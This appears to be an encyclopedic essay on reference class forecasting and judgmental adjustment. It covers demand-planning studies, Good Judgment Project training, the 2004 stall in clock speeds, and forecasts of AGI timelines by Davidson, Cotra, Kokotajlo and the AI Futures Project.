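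Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. They also thought that some questions, such as when researchers would find a cure for leukaemia, had so little relevant past data that experts would have to rely on the facts of the case alone. Muehlhauser recommends combining several loose classes for questions like these. Kahneman and Tversky's formula still implies that weak knowledge of the case justifies only a small adjustment, but the forecaster would have no record from which to estimate the correlation.

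### What happens when people adjust forecasts

Much of the evidence on adjustment comes from companies that forecast demand for their products. Software produces a forecast from past sales, and planners change it to allow for things the sales data doesn't include, such as a coming promotion. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) reported on more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) published a fuller analysis in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

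Planners at the food company changed 91% of the software's forecasts. The retailer's planners changed only about 8%, but they had over 26,000 forecasts to handle each week. Outside the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones had little effect or reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners risk a large change only when they have good information, and that they often make small ones to show that they are doing their job.

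Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. At the companies other than the retailer, more than a third of upward adjustments raised forecasts that were already too high. If those companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

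At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The comparison was unfair to the planners, because they were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, while the software was forecasting the most likely demand. But the planners called both numbers "forecasts" and had never decided what chance of running out of stock was acceptable.

Earlier field studies had found similar patterns. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), studies of a British healthcare company found that managers were good at spotting which statistical forecasts needed changing, and that their changes improved accuracy overall but made the forecasts too optimistic. Another study found that experienced warehouse planners outperformed a statistical method when demand was highly variable, but not when it was steady.

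Fildes and Goodwin have since worked with about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, with less favourable results for planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023), in *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, found that adjusting a forecast improved its accuracy and reduced its bias only about half the time. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) again found that downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, but found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. Planners seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead. This weakens the idea that large adjustments succeed because planners know something important.

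Correcting planners' biases has worked better. In the 2025 paper, a statistical correction to the adjusted forecasts improved accuracy. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, describes research by Brau and colleagues in which a machine learned the bias in people's adjustments and removed it. This was more accurate than plain adjustment in the laboratory and in most field tests. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) proposes another way to combine planners' judgement with algorithms, and reports that it cut planning time by 38% in an online experiment.

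Companies are also starting to use AI for one or both stages. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that managers react more strongly to errors by an AI system than to errors by a traditional model that performs equally well. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) gives the adjustment itself to a language model, which may make only certain kinds of change and must support each one with evidence. Human planners seldom provide such evidence, and none of the four British companies kept effective records of why planners had changed a forecast.

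These results favour making few adjustments, each for a specific reason that should have a large effect. Muehlhauser's miracle fruit example meets both conditions. But a statistical correction needs many past adjustments with known outcomes, so it can't be used for unprecedented events. The finding about upward adjustments is also hard to apply to new technologies. The planners had an obvious reason to hope for high sales, but it is often unclear which way a forecaster's hopes or fears about a new technology will bias the forecast.

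### Training in base rates

The Good Judgment Project studied questions closer to Muehlhauser's hard cases. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a missile test or a leader's fall from power. The project randomly assigned some of them to about an hour of training in skills such as finding comparison classes, averaging estimates and avoiding common biases. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, measured by the squared gap between the probabilities and what happened.

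Random assignment makes this good evidence that the training worked, but not that it worked because of base rates. In the first year, the project trained another group to build scenarios, without the lessons on comparison classes, and their accuracy improved about as much.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to record which principles they had used. Using comparison classes was the only principle significantly associated with better forecasts. Kokotajlo wondered whether questions with a good comparison class were just easier. The project's scoring largely rules out this explanation, because it compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question.

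*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) calls the tick-box evidence "far from decisive", because people often misremember how they reached a judgement. The researchers trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations and applied it to 69,263 forecasts from the project. Forecasters whose explanations scored higher for comparison classes were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. In the fourth year, the correlation was 0.33 using the program's scores and only 0.15 using the forecasters' own reports. In a separate tournament with 485 paid forecasters not working in teams, the correlation was 0.18.

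Accurate forecasters also wrote longer explanations, and longer explanations are more likely to mention past cases. But the use of comparison classes predicted accuracy significantly better than length did in both sets of data. So did a measure of how much the writer weighed conflicting perspectives, which had a correlation of 0.28 in the project's data. This fits Muehlhauser's advice to consult several views, although careful or knowledgeable people may write this way and also forecast well for other reasons.

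Tetlock advises forecasters to start from an outside view and then adjust it cautiously with an inside view, and superforecasters often average several reference classes. But the project did not assign people to start from one view or the other, so it did not test whether the order matters. Most of its questions also concerned events less than a year away.

A Norwegian tournament asked about events further ahead, 521 days on average. Paal says in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that its results did not corroborate the benefit of training, but they could hardly have done so, because its best forecasters received none. Those forecasters still scored almost exactly as well as the project's superforecasters did on their first forecasts, so the training may have contributed little to the very best forecasters' performance.

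### The end of rising clock speeds

Muehlhauser's main example of a successful inside view is the speed of computer processors. For decades, each generation of chips carried out successive operations faster than the last. On an outside view, he wrote, the trend would probably continue, since it had already survived several changes in technology. Someone who understood the physics could instead predict that it would stop around 2005, because the energy used by each operation was falling more slowly than the number of operations per second was rising. The trend did stop in 2004, for that reason. A reader asked whether experts had generally predicted this or whether it only looked obvious afterwards.

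A researcher working for Muehlhauser investigated and posted the findings in the comments on *Model Combination and Adjustment*. Engineers had kept chips cool by lowering the voltage as they made transistors smaller. To continue, they also had to lower the voltage at which a transistor switches on. But each 100-millivolt reduction in that threshold lets about ten times as much current leak through when the transistor is off. Once the leakage became serious, engineers could not keep lowering the voltage, and running chips faster produced too much heat.

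Robert Dennard and his colleagues described this leakage in 1974. In 1995, Dennard and two others concluded that it would remain manageable until 2004. The semiconductor industry warned in the 2001 edition of its standard roadmap that a "Red Brick Wall" of problems without known solutions could block progress as early as 2003. The researcher judged that the industry had foreseen the obstacles and their timing quite accurately, but found nobody who had predicted that they would stop the rise.

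The same roadmaps projected speeds that were far too high. The 2005 edition projected that clock speeds would grow by about 17% a year until 2022, or nearly fivefold over ten years. The 2007 edition cut the growth rate to about 8%, which would roughly double speeds over ten years, and was the first to list the maximum power a chip can dissipate as a separate limit. Later editions cut the rate again. The roadmaps described their figures as targets rather than predictions, so they may not show what engineers privately expected. When the researcher asked Dennard about this, Dennard replied that betting against Moore's Law "was often a losing game".

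These findings undermine Muehlhauser's example. Engineers could tell from the physics which obstacles were coming and when, but not whether they would find a way round them. Current was also leaking through the thin insulating layer inside each transistor, but in 2007 Intel launched chips with a new insulating material that reduced this leakage. Someone forecasting clock speeds in 2001 would have needed a base rate for how often the industry had overcome such obstacles before. Combining that base rate with the physics would have given a forecast with a real chance of either a continued rise or a sudden stop. That forecast would have been better than the roadmap's figures, but less confident than the inside view in Muehlhauser's post.

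Muehlhauser also chose the example after he knew how it turned out. A fair test of the inside view would count every physical argument that chip progress was about to stall, including the ones engineers proved wrong.

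## Use in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

*Model Combination and Adjustment* did not forecast when advanced AI would arrive, but one of its first readers tried to in a comment. The reader knew of only two outside views that gave a date: Kurzweil's, which treats AI as one technology following a trend, and Hanson's, which treats it as a transition in the whole economy. The reader preferred Hanson's because machines that beat people at everything would draw on many technologies. The trend in computing power had also begun only around 1940, by the economist William Nordhaus's account, and might stop. The reader proposed giving three quarters of the weight to Hanson's growth transitions and one quarter to current trends, in hardware and in other things that matter to AI, but admitted not knowing how to do this in practice. Hardware had a long record to extrapolate, but the reader had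 no comparable forecast for the rest.

Six weeks after the post appeared, Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor known for work on decision theory, applied it to a different question in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), which was whether a small team with very high standards of proof could build a safe AI. He argued that the team's design would settle many philosophical questions, perhaps for ever, and that the team would very probably get something wrong because philosophers have fully solved almost no significant problem. He did not object to Muehlhauser's advice but found it "harder to apply" than Yudkowsky's. He asked readers which other reference classes to use, and what the team could know that would justify a more hopeful adjustment.

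One reader replied that the class was biased, because people stop calling a problem philosophy once someone solves it. Wei Dai answered that those were mostly problems whose solutions people could check by proof or experiment, and the questions involved in safe AI did not seem to be of that kind. Yudkowsky said he did not see philosophers who disagree about free will as members of his reference class, because they think and work so differently from him. Wei Dai asked whether the class should include the inventors of utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory, who had missed problems that others later found in their ideas. Muehlhauser had hoped people would discuss how much weight each class deserved, but here they argued about who belonged in the class, much as in reference class tennis.

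### Davidson's four reference classes

The fullest worked example came eight years later, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Davidson forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defining it as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person hears how much research and computing power have gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should have given in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

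He began with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from past trials. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success on the next trial. If each year from 1957 to 2020 counts as a failed trial, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%. But the rule would also have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

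Davidson therefore replaced the rule's starting chance of one half with a much lower "first-trial probability", written 1/*N*. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

The number *v* determines how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson usually sets it to 1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then means an even chance of success within 299 years. With 64 failed years, the calculation is:

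chance of AGI in 2021 = 1 / (300 + 64) = 1/364

chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 = 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

chance of AGI by the end of 2036 = 4.2%

Without the 64 failures, the chance over 16 years would have been 5.1%. The failures make little difference because someone who expected the work to take centuries would not be surprised by 64 years without success. The result depends mainly on the first-trial probability, with 1/100 giving 8.9% and 1/1000 giving 1.5%. Davidson used four reference classes to choose this probability.

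| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; a cautious estimate is 1/300 and an optimistic one 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | If each had a high chance, several would arrive every decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
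| Technologies that transformed work and society | Assumes two so far in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Yearly rate at which mathematicians settle open conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The mathematical conjectures provide the best data but resemble AGI least. The first class is the most relevant, but its eleven examples are all successes, which Davidson tried to allow for in his cautious estimate. Two of the classes give only upper limits, which a forecaster cannot average with estimates. In describing the method, Muehlhauser assumes that every class yields a forecast and does not explain how to use a class that only rules some forecasts out.

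Davidson favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and chose 1/300, "perhaps higher", as his best guess, without using a formula to combine the classes. He called all four arguments fairly weak, and said he had picked these classes because he could get usable numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant. His reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, but he was not sure what probabilities those would give.

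### Weighting the variants

Counting calendar years treats 1960 and 2020 alike, although researchers put far more work and computing power into AI in 2020. Davidson made two other versions of the model to allow for this. One counts each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as a trial, and the other counts each 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so many trials would take place by 2036. His central estimates of the chance of advanced AI by that year were 4% using calendar years, 8% using research work and 15% using computation.

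He then combined the three versions, with some weight on the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. He chose the weights by intuition.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research work | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
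| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The three estimates also use different assumptions about when serious research began and how fast research and computing power will grow.

These are starting weights, which Davidson updates based on how likely each version made it that AGI would not arrive by 2020. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000. The first implied a 61% chance of no AGI by 2020 and the second a 94% chance, so the weights become 39% and 61%. This is one way to get evidence about weights for an event that has never happened. But 64 years of evidence moved each weight by only 11 percentage points, so the result still depends heavily on the starting weights.

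Someone could object that people have tried to automate their work since the earliest societies, so the count of failures should start much earlier. If the count starts in 5000 BC and every year is weighted equally, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives only a 0.22% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson replied that ancient years should count for less because technology advanced much more slowly then. When he weighted years by technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as 139 modern years, and the forecast was 3.1%.

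The research group Epoch AI explained the framework in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). One reader objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" with its own probability. Davidson had partly anticipated this objection. Dividing the years into months hardly changes the result if the forecaster keeps the chance of success over a longer period, such as 20 years, the same. He also tried models in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes success in the first years very unlikely. If the chance of AGI in the first 100 years stays the same, requiring two achievements raises the 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The reader could still object that the forecaster has to guess the chance over the longer period.

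Davidson suggested testing the method on a list of things that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century. His suggestion resembles Hanson's 2005 proposal to collect past predictions of unprecedented events. Davidson left this test for future work, so his report does not show whether the method gives well-calibrated forecasts.

His general procedure is very close to Muehlhauser's. He lists several reference classes, draws a constraint from each, weights them by relevance and leaves other evidence for a later adjustment. But he does not credit the 2013 post, and the only 2013 work by Muehlhauser that he cites is about the definition of AGI. He thanks Muehlhauser for comments and Hanson for reviewing the whole report, so he may have known the post, but that does not show it influenced him.

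### Cotra's estimates and later progress

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra combined several hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. One starts from the computation a human brain does while a person grows up, which Davidson put at about 10²⁴ operations. Another starts from the computation in all the nervous systems that led to humans, which Cotra estimated at 10⁴¹. Others concern the training of neural networks and differ in how much time each piece of training experience covers. Cotra divided 90% of the weight among these hypotheses and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

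In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread, Cotra wrote that when two people disagree about such weights, "a lot of the action is in hard-to-access mental alchemy", and each should expect the other to be hard to persuade. Her experience suggests that people can state their weights precisely and still be unable to explain them. A comment in the thread linked to Muehlhauser's post, but it came about six months after her report, so it isn't evidence that she had used the post.

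Other forecasters have treated Cotra's model as only one source of evidence. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated several of its inputs, such as the future cost of computation. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, they expected transformative AI later than the date the model gives with their estimates as inputs. They must have doubted part of the model or given weight to considerations outside it.

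Epoch AI later reviewed forecasts of this kind and combined them using weights from its team. Longterm Wiki reports that the team rated Cotra's model the most compelling inside view, with a median of about 2052, and Davidson's the best outside view, with a median after 2100. Epoch AI kept such models separate from forecasts that people made by overall judgement, because those people had already taken other evidence into account. Averaging the two groups as if they were independent could count the same evidence twice.

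Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about what AI systems could do, so his model counts a year of rapid progress without AGI as another failure. Adding the five years from 2021 through 2025 to the original 64 failed years lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9% in the calculation for calendar years. Davidson calculated that his combined estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Yet AI systems became far more capable over those five years, and many people reasonably took this as a sign that AGI was closer.

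A forecaster can correct for this in the adjustment, but the adjustment then has to be very large. Moving from 4.6% to 50% would take evidence about 21 times more likely if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't. The forecast would then depend mostly on the forecaster's judgement of that ratio, and much less on the reference classes, despite the work that went into them.

Progress can bear more directly on Cotra's hypotheses, because they depend on computing power. In 2020 the largest training run, for the language model GPT-3, used about 3 × 10²³ operations. Companies have since used well over the 10²⁴ operations of the lifetime estimate. Someone who considers only whether AGI has arrived should give that estimate less weight, though someone impressed by what the larger models can do might give it more.

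### Kokotajlo's case against the term

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo argued that people were using the term for too many different things, including reference classes, extrapolated trends, expert opinion, corrections for bias and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. Some people called Cotra's model an outside view and others an inside view. His rough impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He thought that methods with little evidence behind them were benefiting from the good reputation of reference class forecasting. His example of proper use was Davidson's four reference classes.

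Kokotajlo also objected to a common way of forecasting, in which people take some outside views, add inside views if they feel expert enough, and average everything with weights chosen by intuition. He wrote that this was neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the forecasting tournaments, and admitted that he had done it himself. Muehlhauser's method instead uses the inside view to adjust the combined forecast, but its weights also come from judgement when there is no track record, so part of the objection applies to it too. Kokotajlo still considered combining methods a useful tool, which he called "foxy aggregation", and asked people to say when they were using it.

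After Yudkowsky commented on the post, Kokotajlo added a distinction between reference classes and analogies. A reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance to the case than an analogy, which can rest on a few loose similarities. By this standard, Hanson's handful of growth transitions is an analogy, as are most of the classes people have proposed for AI. Combining several analogies may still help, but good results from large classes of similar projects are weak evidence of how well this works.

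A later reviewer thought the post was too absolute. The reviewer noted that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", which remain useful, and said that remembering to take an outside view had often improved their own predictions. They wanted people to ask one another what they meant by "outside view" instead of dropping the term. Kokotajlo called this advice very sensible but stood by his stronger version. Another reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's argument an "outside view" overstated its strength, but kept both terms. This reviewer used "outside view" for the search for patterns and "inside view" for the search for mechanisms, and thought neither label implied that the reasoning was good.

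Reference classes can be useful even when there are many to choose from. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project usually faced this choice and still seemed to benefit from using reference classes, though their questions often had much closer precedents than AGI has.

### Forecasts since 2025

Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts rely mainly on a causal model. The project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste", the ability to judge which research is worth doing, and finally speeds up its own development. The accompanying post also discusses forecasts based on computing power and on benchmark scores, and gives separate forecasts for Kokotajlo and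 his colleague Eli Lifland.

The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before that point. No past case directly shows how large this speedup should be, so an outside view would not have provided the estimate. The size of the change also shows how sensitive a causal model can be to a few assumptions.

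Reference classes are more prominent in the dispute over whether AI is a "normal technology". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued for that view in 2025, compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because their owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. This class is good evidence about how quickly organisations adopt an invention, but much weaker evidence about when researchers will produce a given AI system. A forecaster could therefore use electricity to predict the spread of AI and another method to predict its abilities, without weighing one against the other. The two questions become harder to separate if AI systems can do the work of adoption themselves, since the delays with electricity came from people.
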